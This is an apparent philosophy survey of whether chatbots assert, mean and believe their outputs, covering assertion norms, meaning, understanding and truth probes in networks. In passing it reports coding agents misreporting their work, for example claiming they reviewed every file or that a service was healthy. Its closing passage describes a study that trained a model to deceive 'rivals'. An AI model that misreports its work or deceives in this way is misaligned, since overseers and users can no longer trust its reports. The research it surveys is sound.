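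Users don't necessarily make a chatbot answerable by treating it as answerable, even if norms depend on how people treat one another. Petruzella argues that anyone who treats an output as a claim, open to challenge and retraction, has entered a practice with norms and can't exempt whichever topics he likes. This seems right about the user, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has taken on any obligation. In the practice Brandom describes, participants hold one another to what they say, so the chatbot would also have to hold the user to what he says. Chatbots do sometimes point out that a user has contradicted himself, which is at least the right kind of behaviour.

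Better behaviour wouldn't settle the question, however. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible under it. It can't be necessary, because we hold people responsible for norms they break. The paper also cites Raphaël Millière's criticism that the usual training methods produce "shallow alignment", by which he means that they instil habits such as refusing certain requests, but not the ability to reason about what to do when norms conflict in an unfamiliar case. Researchers could test for a similar shallowness in how chatbots handle objections by raising good and bad ones on unfamiliar subjects and seeing whether a chatbot gives way only to the good ones. If it did, that would be evidence that it responds to reasons, but whether anyone could blame it would still be an open question.

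### Whether a chatbot has anything to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn treat blame as central to assertion. They require a descriptive function, and they also require that an asserter be open to sanction, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne divide the sanction requirement into three conditions.

- Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
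- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn argue for the last condition using the example of a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People are therefore tracking its credibility, and it responds to this. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything, or that pressing the button is a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that what is missing is harm to the thermometer from a bad record.

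Butlin and Viebahn deny that a base model's outputs have a descriptive function, but they accept that the outputs of a model fine-tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may have one. People can keep track of how reliable such a model is, and training on human feedback shapes it according to how credible people find its answers. It may therefore meet the first two conditions on sanction, but it fails the third. In a passage about Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, which Löhr quotes, Butlin and Viebahn write that such systems "do not have interests of their own", so nothing can be good or bad for them. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

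The thermometer example doesn't show that a speaker needs interests to make claims, because a thermometer also lacks nearly everything else that claiming might require. It doesn't understand the word "degrees", it can't give a reason for a reading, and it recalibrates whenever someone presses the button, whether or not the reading was wrong. A better test would be a speaker that understood its words, gave reasons and corrected itself only when it had reason to, but had no interests. People's intuitions about such a speaker are much less clear, and advanced chatbots are controversial partly because they come close to being one.

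Sambrotta objects, conversely, that all of these conditions together are too weak, because a system could satisfy them and still not respond to inferential norms. If he is right, giving the thermometer an interest in its own reputation wouldn't make it a speaker either. That also seems plausible.

Small children are a problem for the conditions on sanction. According to Williams and Bayne, toddlers aren't sensitive to their reputations as adults are, and losing credibility isn't bad for them in any robust sense. The second claim is doubtful, since a toddler may be harmed if her parents stop believing her about stomach aches. But the first is enough for her to fail the conditions, so if she asserts that the bridge is closed, assertion doesn't require sanctionability. Williams and Bayne treat both toddlers and chatbots as partial cases.

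Another response is to keep the conditions and apply them to claims in the narrow sense. Nobody holds a toddler to "Bridge closed!", roughly for the reason Butlin and Viebahn give, which is that people can't yet call her to account. As she gets older, she comes to care whether people believe her, and they start to hold her to what she says. Butlin and Viebahn's argument may therefore be a better account of claiming than of asserting.

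LaMDA dates from 2021 and Sparrow from 2022, so later systems may do better. Training has changed least in this respect. Developers now rely more on graders and feedback, but this makes the model sensitive to credibility only during training. If a driver stops trusting the finished chatbot, its weights don't change unless the company later trains on his complaint.

Memory makes more of a difference. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes agents on social media that make plans and take notes on people they decide to remember, though they sometimes forget to. Such an agent could note that a driver had caught its mistake about a bridge, and check the traffic feed before answering him again. It would then be sensitive to its standing with the person it had misled, which neither LaMDA nor the thermometer could be.

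Withdrawing a model that users have stopped trusting may look like a sanction, but it punishes the model only if the model is worse off for it. People throw away inaccurate thermometers too, without punishing them. The strongest argument that something could be bad for a model involves agents with tasks to finish. Suppose an agent needs a reviewer's approval to install a fix, and the reviewer has stopped believing its reports. Its loss of credibility now prevents it from reaching its goal. If caring about something in its surroundings is enough for having interests, and if steadily pursuing a goal is a form of caring, then the agent has something to lose. Both steps are open to dispute, but the verdict on LaMDA and Sparrow doesn't automatically apply to such an agent.

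### Whose goal it is

Reto Gubelmann would reject the step from pursuing a goal to caring about it. His argument has a pragmatist half and a Kantian half. The pragmatist half starts from an idea he takes from Wittgenstein and Searle, that the basic unit of language is something a person does with words for some purpose. A speech act is an action, and actions require intentions. Language models have no intentions, he argues, so they aren't speakers.

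To support the claim about intentions, Gubelmann asks whether we can distinguish a system's malfunctioning from its doing wrong on purpose. A police officer may misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong one. ChatGPT might give someone hopeless advice about hunting deer. He thinks asking whether it was protecting the deer would make sense only if that goal could be its own, and not just another mechanism its developers had imposed on it.

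Gubelmann uses Kant's contrast between mechanisms and organisms to argue that a language model's goals always belong to someone else. A watchmaker determines everything a watch will do and sets the standard by which it works or fails. An organism keeps itself going, as even a single cell does by maintaining the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and nobody gave it the standard by which it succeeds or fails. In Gubelmann's view, having goals begins with this self-maintenance, and the intentions of more complex animals build on it. A language model does nothing to keep itself in existence, so it has no goals of its own.

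The malfunction test is less decisive than it may have seemed when chatbots only answered questions. When a coding agent says it reviewed every file and its own record shows otherwise, investigators have good reason to ask whether it misread the record or was producing whatever would be accepted, because the two faults call for different repairs. Gubelmann can answer that the aim of being accepted came from training, but then his argument depends entirely on where goals come from. People also get many of their goals from outside, through evolution and upbringing. A press officer speaks for purposes her employer chose, but she has made them her own, and it isn't obvious that only something that repairs its own cells could make goals its own. Every speaker we know of has been an organism, but until recently there were no other candidates. Gubelmann himself suggests that language models may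 be first steps towards non-biological organisms, which would then be able to speak.

### Someone to complain to

Löhr is concerned more with what the person talking to a chatbot is owed than with what the chatbot is. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes an apology or an excuse to you, but not to people in general. After a self-driving car crash, by contrast, strangers and courts can also demand an account.

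Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the assistant is still learning. Amazon has to answer for some things, such as racist remarks or delivering socks instead of chocolate. But if Alexa says that the sun is shining and it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be out of place to resent Amazon, because nobody there chose the sentence or could have predicted it. This leaves the owner with no one who owes him an answer. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, and he argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for the company doesn't close it.

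Löhr thinks this leaves two options. We can broaden the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or we can deny that chatbots speak, which he thinks would leave us with no language for describing what they do. He prefers the first. The second isn't as bad as he suggests, though. People can say that a satnav "told" them to take a wrong turn, and be understood, without settling whether it performed a speech act.

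The gap also depends partly on what companies agree to. Löhr's example relies on a product that changes itself after the sale, but many present chatbots keep notes about a user while their weights stay fixed. The company therefore chose the network that produced the sentence, even if it couldn't foresee the sentence. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law doesn't treat a chatbot as a speaker, so responsibility for harm done by its words has to fall on the user or the company. In a defamation case in Georgia, OpenAI argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. A court or a legislature could decide otherwise, and the driver might then get his petrol money back. Löhr would rightly say that compensation from a company is not the same as the speaker admitting its mistake to you, but most people who take a pointless detour would probably be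 satisfied with the money.

### Certificates in place of a speaker

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) proposes one remedy for cases where nobody is answerable for a machine's verdict. In matters such as law, health and public accusations, a system may give a flat yes or no only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

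The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without having constructed a proof of it. He wouldn't assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in π, because nobody had proved either possibility. Jülich adopts this restriction on assertion but not Brouwer's theory of truth. "Undetermined" means that the system isn't entitled to a verdict, though the accusation may still be true.

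The system asserts a proposition if it has an adequate certificate for that proposition and none against it, and denies it if the reverse is true. If the system has neither certificate, or both, it returns "Undetermined" with the reason.

Jülich's example is a fictional cabinet secretary who leases out public oil reserves and may have taken money from the companies. The declared standard for serious corruption requires, among other things, below-market leases, a benefit of at least $500,000, and an official finding that one was given in exchange for the other. At first the records establish only that the secretary held office and awarded the leases. The available documents put the payments between $300,000 and $800,000, so they may fall short of the threshold, and no official body has found an exchange. The system must answer "Undetermined", although an ordinary chatbot might have said that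 corruption was likely. Later a congressional committee finds that the secretary took the payments in return for favourable terms, and new documents put them between $760,000 and $840,000. The system may now assert that the secretary's conduct meets the standard, because there is evidence for every element.

Corruption is harder for the system to deny than to assert, because asserting it takes one act and one payment that fit the standard, while denying it means ruling out every act and payment that might. An innocent official could therefore stay "Undetermined" for years, which itself looks suspicious. Jülich suggests that systems should also assess specific allegations, because disproving one element of an allegation is enough to defeat it.

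The third answer can't always be eliminated. If a system guaranteed a yes or a no with a sound certificate for every case in its scope, anyone could settle any of those cases by running the system and reading the certificate. So the guarantee is possible only where a method for settling every case exists. Elsewhere, a system that always answers yes or no must sometimes answer without grounds, treat a missing proof as a disproof, or exclude the hard cases without saying so.

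Certificates separate the two things Brandom's scorekeeping tracks, commitment and entitlement. Jülich says explicitly that a certificate supplies grounds but not responsibility, and that accepting responsibility doesn't supply grounds. An unsigned proof found in a drawer is similar. Whoever reads it can state the theorem and defend it, but until somebody does, nobody has claimed anything. A citizen who reads the certificate and repeats the accusation makes the claim herself, and she can defend it much better than someone who only has a chatbot's word.

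A certificate also gives challengers something definite to attack, but it can't reply to them. In Jülich's example, a citizen accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. The institutions that set it have to answer. The entitlement also depends on how good the declared standard is. If the committee was corrupt, its finding could still meet that standard, and the certificate would pass it on with authority it didn't deserve.

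The proposal also doesn't extend easily to ordinary conversation. The system has to identify exactly which proposition a sentence puts forward before it can check for a certificate, and Jülich doesn't claim to have solved that problem for free-flowing text. "The bridge is closed" is an easy case, since the barrier's log could serve as the certificate. The driver could check the log before he turned round and show it to his friend afterwards. But he could get an apology for the detour only if the highways agency or the chatbot's maker had agreed to take responsibility for the log's contents.

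## Meaning and understanding

An auditor can check a certificate for "The bridge is closed" only if the chatbot's words express the proposition that the bridge is closed. Some philosophers think the words express nothing. Others think they have their ordinary meaning, but disagree about whether we can infer anything about the chatbot from this.

- Does the output have a meaning?
- Does the system mean anything by it?
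- Does the system understand it?

In ordinary conversation, a speaker's words usually have a meaning, and she understands them and means what they say. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. Her sentence is meaningful and false, so she would lose the point in a trivia contest, but it isn't what she meant. Austin's reader of Latin produces meaningful words without understanding them or meaning anything by them, while the microphone tester understands her sentence but doesn't mean it.

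A chatbot might mean nothing by its sentences and understand none of them, even if each sentence has its ordinary meaning. It would matter more if the sentences themselves had no meaning, because the chatbot would then express no proposition. It would have nothing to assert, and anyone who called its answer false would be mistaken.

### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

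Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers can see what it is, so they think she is talking about a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined which of the two words "bat" she used, even though her hearers had no way of guessing it.

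Intentions also seem to settle what many unambiguous words contribute to a sentence's meaning. "Malik is quite tall", said of a 130-centimetre five-year-old, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that a string of letters has no meaning by itself. It could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect it to the conventions of one of them, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do this.

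These attitudes can be implicit, so the argument doesn't require children to have theories about conventions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept explains why she says what she says.

They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions.

- A program cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, and the tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning.
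- "Bat" receives the same code number whether the text is about animals or baseball.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing about its design tells it that its input is language.
- When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks among them partly at random.

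The point about "bat" is weak because it describes only what goes into the network. Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer, the dominant design for language models, gives each token a generic vector (a list of numbers) and then refines it layer by layer using the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can therefore end up quite different from the one in a sentence about baseball. Similarly, a network of this kind could have learned about proteins, but we can't infer from this what a particular network represents once it has learned English. None of this shows that a model intends to talk about animals, but it removes some reasons for thinking that it couldn't.

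Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. In their view, the user in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the answer, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and compare it to how a reader would interpret a sentence that an ant happened to trace while crawling through sand.

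The comparison with the ant fails when the conversation continues. If the user asks what bats eat, the chatbot will probably mention insects or fruit. His interpretation of the first answer helps him predict the second, whereas no interpretation of the ant's trail would help Sita predict where the ant would crawl next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the chatbot's answers fit together only because the text it learned from did. That may be true, but then something in the network distinguishes the two kinds of bat, and the distinction isn't just in the user's imagination.

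### Borrowing a word

According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, what a word refers to depends largely on its history, and speakers may know very little about that history. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this view to argue that the words language models produce may refer to things in the world.

Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel instead. The name he uses refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech,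 but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false about it.

Suppose a language model is trained on the sentence Luke read and makes the same mistake. Like Luke, it has never met Peano and has no true beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that these gaps can't be what prevents the model's word from referring. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to use it competently. Most people would presumably say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber.

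Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, which may require a minimal, implicit intention to use those words as others do. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, even if its words do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that history matters but say that it isn't enough. Kripke himself thought that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it with the same reference. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor when she uses it for the aardvark. A general intention to speak as others do wouldn't resolve the ambiguity of "bat" either, because other people use the word for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment.

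This is a good reply to anyone who thinks history is sufficient. But the deference Hattiangadi and Schoubye require is undemanding. Someone like Luke defers if he acquired his concept of Peano by reading the sentence and that concept explains his later uses of the name. Whether a trained network has anything that plays this role is partly an empirical question, and the fact that "bat" always has the same code number doesn't settle it.

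Hattiangadi and Schoubye use another thought experiment against a related view, on which outputs get their meaning because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. In it, a community's language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so the weights don't reflect what the words mean. An externalist should expect this. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people there would have had much the same beliefs about it as we had about water, but their word "water" referred to something else. If meaning can differ between people who think alike, it can also differ between networks with the same weights.

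In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari argues that models don't belong to any linguistic community because members can speak cooperatively with one another and models can't. But he accepts that very young children can't cooperate in the required sense either. By this standard, the toddler at the bridge isn't a member, but when she says "Bridge closed!" her word "bridge" surely refers to bridges.

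### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots probably have no intentions to communicate, but deny that a sentence needs such intentions to have meaning, even when a person says it.

Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence from how people produce speech. A speaker starts with a concept, such as that of a dog, which activates the word "dog" in her mental lexicon and, more weakly, related words such as "cat" and "bone". Later stages turn the most active word into sound. Sometimes the wrong word is the most active, and a tennis player who intends to say "racket" says "bat". She has still said "bat", and the word keeps its usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a person utters depends on which entry in her lexicon produced it, and that its meaning depends on where the entry came from. The "racket" that people play tennis with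 goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that neighbours make began as an English imitation of noise.

They argue that language models also select words in this sense. During training, a network learns that "serve" and "fault" tend to appear near the "racket" used in tennis, and "din" and "banging" near the "racket" that means noise, so its vectors for the two words become less similar. It learned both words from text that people wrote, so both have the right history. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are moves in chess although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

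This account can explain Sita's mistake at the window. She said something false because her entry for the animal produced the word. The two sides are closer than they look, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to what the speaker does, which is similar to selecting an entry. The two sides disagree about slips, where the speaker is thinking of one thing but says the word for another.

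Slips show that a particular word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend. However, the tennis player was trying to say something in English, so her slip doesn't show that words could have meanings if their producer never intended anything. Support for that claim has to come from the comparison with the chess program. The comparison is fairly good, because people made the rules of chess, just as they made the conventions of English, and the program only has to produce moves that fit those rules.

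Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses, and they think only the speaker's intention can decide who is wearing whose. Stone and Stojnić reply that linguistic rules fix what pronouns refer to. Their best example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex, even though the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. The example shows that grammar can overrule a speaker's intention, but not that grammar always leaves only one reading. According to Stone and Stojnić, each reading of an ambiguous sentence has its own underlying structure. Something then has to determine which structure a chatbot has produced, and the network's internal workings may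 not always do so.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also defend the view that AI outputs have meanings, but they want to revise the theory of meaning to do so. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. They look for the answer outside the network, starting with its causal history, which includes training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. They think existing externalist theories depend too much on how people learn words, so philosophers need to remove whatever is peculiar to people. On one of their proposals, a name that a system uses can denote whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad, and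 that if a famous boxer dominates the training text, a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) goes much further and argues that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and understands what people ask it. Cappelen and Dever treat it as an observation, not a theory, that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what an intention to communicate would amount to in ChatGPT. On their own view, nobody has to explain this, because the usual theories were already wrong about people, and the corrected theory applies to chatbots without further revision.

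Stone and Stojnić's account seems better, since it is odd to make the meaning of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" depend on whether ChatGPT has desires. But their account establishes less. They call meaning "a low bar" and accept that a mindless program that pasted together retrieved passages could meet it. The sensor display at the bridge presumably meets it too. Because ChatGPT's outputs have meaning, we can say that it told Guinzburg something false about reading her essays, but that doesn't make it any more of a speaker than the display.

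### How much a speaker has to understand

Understanding comes in degrees, and the five acts need different amounts and kinds of it.

| Act | What the speaker has to understand | Someone who only just manages |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying | That the words are someone else's, and whose | A messenger who recites a sentence in a language she doesn't know |
| Asserting | Roughly what the sentence says | A layman who says that arithmetic is incomplete, and can add only that some truths about numbers have no proof |
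| Testifying | The same, and what the hearer wants to find out | An eyewitness who knows that "closed" will matter to a driver, but not why the bridge is closed |
| Reporting | How to tell whether the concept fits what she has observed | A toddler who says "Bridge closed!" when she sees the barrier down |
| Claiming | What follows from the sentence, and what would count against it | An engineer who can say which measurements would prove her wrong, but couldn't have designed the bridge |

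The messenger can recite the sentence, but she can't translate it, shorten it or answer a question about it. Even a fluent speaker may not know exactly what she is relaying. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in a window, without learning which kind of bat, and later tells someone what she heard. But a messenger who summarises has to know which details she can leave out. If the keeper said that the bridge was closed to lorries, and she tells a car driver only that it is closed, she has misrepresented the keeper.

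Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can assert that a tree is a beech but can't report it, because nothing she sees in the tree leads her to say "beech" rather than "elm". She can still report that there is a tree. A botanist who has read everything about beeches but never learned to recognise one would be in the same position, so more theoretical knowledge doesn't necessarily make someone a better reporter.

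A claimant should see the obvious consequences of a sentence unaided and recognise less obvious ones when someone points them out, but doesn't need to see all of them, which nobody can do. A layman may state the incompleteness theorem and then have to send a friend to a logician when she asks whether it means that sums sometimes come out wrong. He has still asserted the theorem, though he can't do much to defend it himself.

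### The octopus and after

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, but the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

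If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about Izzy, the octopus's words might still refer to bears. The argument is better read as showing that the octopus can't apply the word "bear" to anything, so it couldn't report a bear even if one were beside it.

Few leading systems are now in the octopus's position. As Williams and Bayne observe, most of them process images and sound as well as text, so the islander could send a photograph. Tools have made at least as much difference. A coding agent can run its own program and find out that it crashes, and the chatbot with the live traffic feed receives an entry that depends on the actual barrier. But models with access to the world don't always use it. For example, they sometimes describe images that nobody has given them.

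Training on human feedback gives a model a weaker connection to the world. Stone and Stojnić point out that raters sometimes prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that corrects him. A model may therefore learn what people like to hear about bridges rather than what is true of them.

A system may also learn more from text alone than the octopus example suggests. Williams and Bayne argue that concepts such as addition, infinity and gene depend mainly on the inferences people draw with them, and that a blind person can partly understand "red". They cite research that found structures inside text-only models corresponding to structures in the world. They conclude that models partly understand many concepts, perhaps better than a young child does. A toddler who says "dino!" at the right picture may have very confused ideas about dinosaurs, whereas a text-only model can explain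 what a dinosaur was but has never had to pick one out.

Almotahari raises a more basic doubt about whether models understand what it is for a sentence to be true. He uses the philosopher Michael Dummett's comparison with chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, understanding truth requires knowing how to use it to regulate what one asserts. According to Almotahari, this means caring about getting things right for a hearer, and models lack the respect for hearers that this requires. In his view, they lack the know-how itself, unlike a violinist with an injured hand, who still knows how to play but can't.

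The comparison with chess is helpful, but it is doubtful that regulating what one says by its truth requires respect for a hearer. A mathematician checking a proof she will never show anyone regulates what she writes by whether it is true, and she has no hearer to respect. A chess player, too, can try to win without respecting her opponent. If a coding agent deletes a sentence from its notes because a test showed it was false, that is at least some evidence that the agent can use the distinction between truth and falsity, whatever its attitude to its users.

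### Where current models fall on the scale

Millière and Buckner distinguish a model's performance on a task from the competence behind it. A model may pass a test because it has seen similar questions, and then fail when the wording changes. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, the agent that added four to-do files to a folder of six and reported a total of fourteen probably didn't lack the concept of addition.

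Cappelen and Dever warn against a related mistake, the performance–existence fallacy, which is to conclude from poor performance that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and wander off in the middle of conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as wrong to conclude that people are mindless because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago. The warning is fair about minds in general, but it is less relevant to whether a system understands enough to perform a particular act. The botanist who can't recognise a beech has a mind, but she still can't report that a tree is a beech.

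On most subjects, a current chatbot easily meets the layman's standard for asserting. It can say more about incompleteness than he can, and it can answer his friend's question about sums. If asserting required only understanding, there would be little dispute about whether chatbots can do it. Reciting a source word for word requires even less understanding, though a summary can go wrong as the messenger's did.

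Reporting is more uneven. The coding agent that wrongly announced that a service was "deployed and healthy" could no doubt have defined "deployed" correctly, but it misapplied the word in this case. Some of the other unfaithful work reports that Yang and colleagues found may reflect carelessness or a bias towards good news more than a failure to understand, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

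The same study comes closest to measuring the understanding that claiming requires, because it tested whether a model could tell when a record fails to support a claim. GPT-6 Astra did much better at this when it was told what kinds of discrepancy to look for. This suggests that the model often understands what a claim commits an agent to but doesn't always use that understanding without help. An engineer who noticed problems with her own report only when given a checklist could still make claims, but her colleagues would want to know what the checklist covered.

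## Belief and communicative intention

A chatbot could fully understand "The bridge is closed" and still not assert it, if asserting also requires certain attitudes. The two main candidates philosophers have proposed are belief, or at least the capacity for it, and an intention about what a hearer will come to think.

### A machine that can't lie

In "Deciding to Believe" (*Problems of the Self*, 1973), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information through sensors, derives some of its internal states from others, and prints sentences. The machine distinguishes propositions it puts forward as true from those it only supposes for the sake of argument. Both the sentences it prints and the internal states behind them can be true or false.

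Williams denied that these states are beliefs. He called them "B-states", and he thought that anyone who spoke of the machine's "assertions" should put the word in heavy scare quotes. His reason was that the machine's state determines what it prints. If it is in the state that goes with the bridge's being closed, it prints that the bridge is closed, and if it prints anything else, it has broken down. It can't print that the bridge is open to mislead someone, or decide to print nothing.

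For Williams, a belief is an inner state that a person's words may represent or misrepresent. A lie can still be an assertion, but the asserter must have beliefs and be able to decide whether to say what she believes. The machine doesn't meet this condition, though a person who never lies does.

Williams thought that the machine could nevertheless know things, such as when a plane leaves. In his example, a woman having an affair runs in and tells her lover "He knows". It would be absurd for the lover to reply that her husband only heard it from the gossip next door and so lacks good reasons. "He knows" means that he has found out, through a chain of information that starts somewhere near the facts. By this standard, the chatbot with the live traffic feed could know that the bridge is closed even if it believes nothing.

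The ability to be insincere may matter less than Williams thought. Suppose an illness makes a woman say exactly what she thinks whenever anyone asks her a question. She still seems to assert things, and she would be an unusually good source. Williams could reply that she also acts on her beliefs in many other ways, and might wish she could keep quiet. If that is why she counts as a believer, the machine's main defect is that its states do so little besides produce print-outs.

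Another objection is that belief and decision may not matter to hearers. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari discusses an example from Freiman and Boaz Miller in which passengers hear the same announcement over an airport loudspeaker, and learn the same thing in the same way, whether an employee or a computer makes it. Someone could therefore concede the word "assertion" to Williams, call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", and say that the difference doesn't matter. That may be right while the announcements are true. But if one is false, passengers can ask whether the employee lied, and they can't ask this about the computer unless it has something like beliefs.

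### What would count as a belief in a network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for a language model's beliefs inside the network, because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. For example, one can pay people for honest forecasts. Suppose a woman announces a confidence of x that the bridge is closed, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. If her real confidence is p, she can expect to receive

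p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

dollars, which is largest when x = p. So she does best by announcing what she really thinks. A model can't spend the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since models didn't plan far ahead. This is less true now that agents carry out long tasks.

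They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a network can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as the capitals of countries.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic and doesn't change with the wording. If it marks "The bridge is closed" as true, it marks "The bridge is not closed" as false.
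- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to output. If researchers make the network treat 75 as smaller than 50, it should start recommending the 75-dollar record player to someone who wants to save money.

A representation could meet the first three criteria without affecting anything the model does. The use criterion therefore comes closest to Williams's idea that beliefs explain what people do.

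### Reading and changing a network's state

As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector h of thousands of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect these vectors for many statements that they know to be true or false, and fit a simple formula that tells the two groups apart:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The weights pick out a direction, and the further h lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Researchers then test the probe on new statements. The probe's input is only h, not the sentence, so using it is like guessing from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading.

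A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers replace the network's activation h with h + αw, where w is the probe's weight vector and α sets the size of the change. They then let the network continue and check whether its output changes as it would after a change in belief.

Early probes did badly on the other criteria. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were very accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained "not". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Collin Burns and colleagues instead searched for a coherent representation, but this method also picks out properties other than truth, such as being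 believed by most Westerners.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used more careful sets of statements. Williams and Bayne report that Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activity of two Llama models along the direction they had found, which made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. This is good evidence of use, but the evidence of uniformity was weaker because the direction for positive statements about cities differed from the direction for negative ones.

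### Saying what it represents as false

Williams's machine couldn't represent the bridge as closed and print that it was open, except by breaking down. Two studies from September 2026 test whether language models can represent one thing and output another. Both evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false case above every true one.

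In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret value, 0 or 1, and had an "ally" or a "rival" ask for it. In training, a true answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a true one lost 2. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way gave rivals the wrong value every time.

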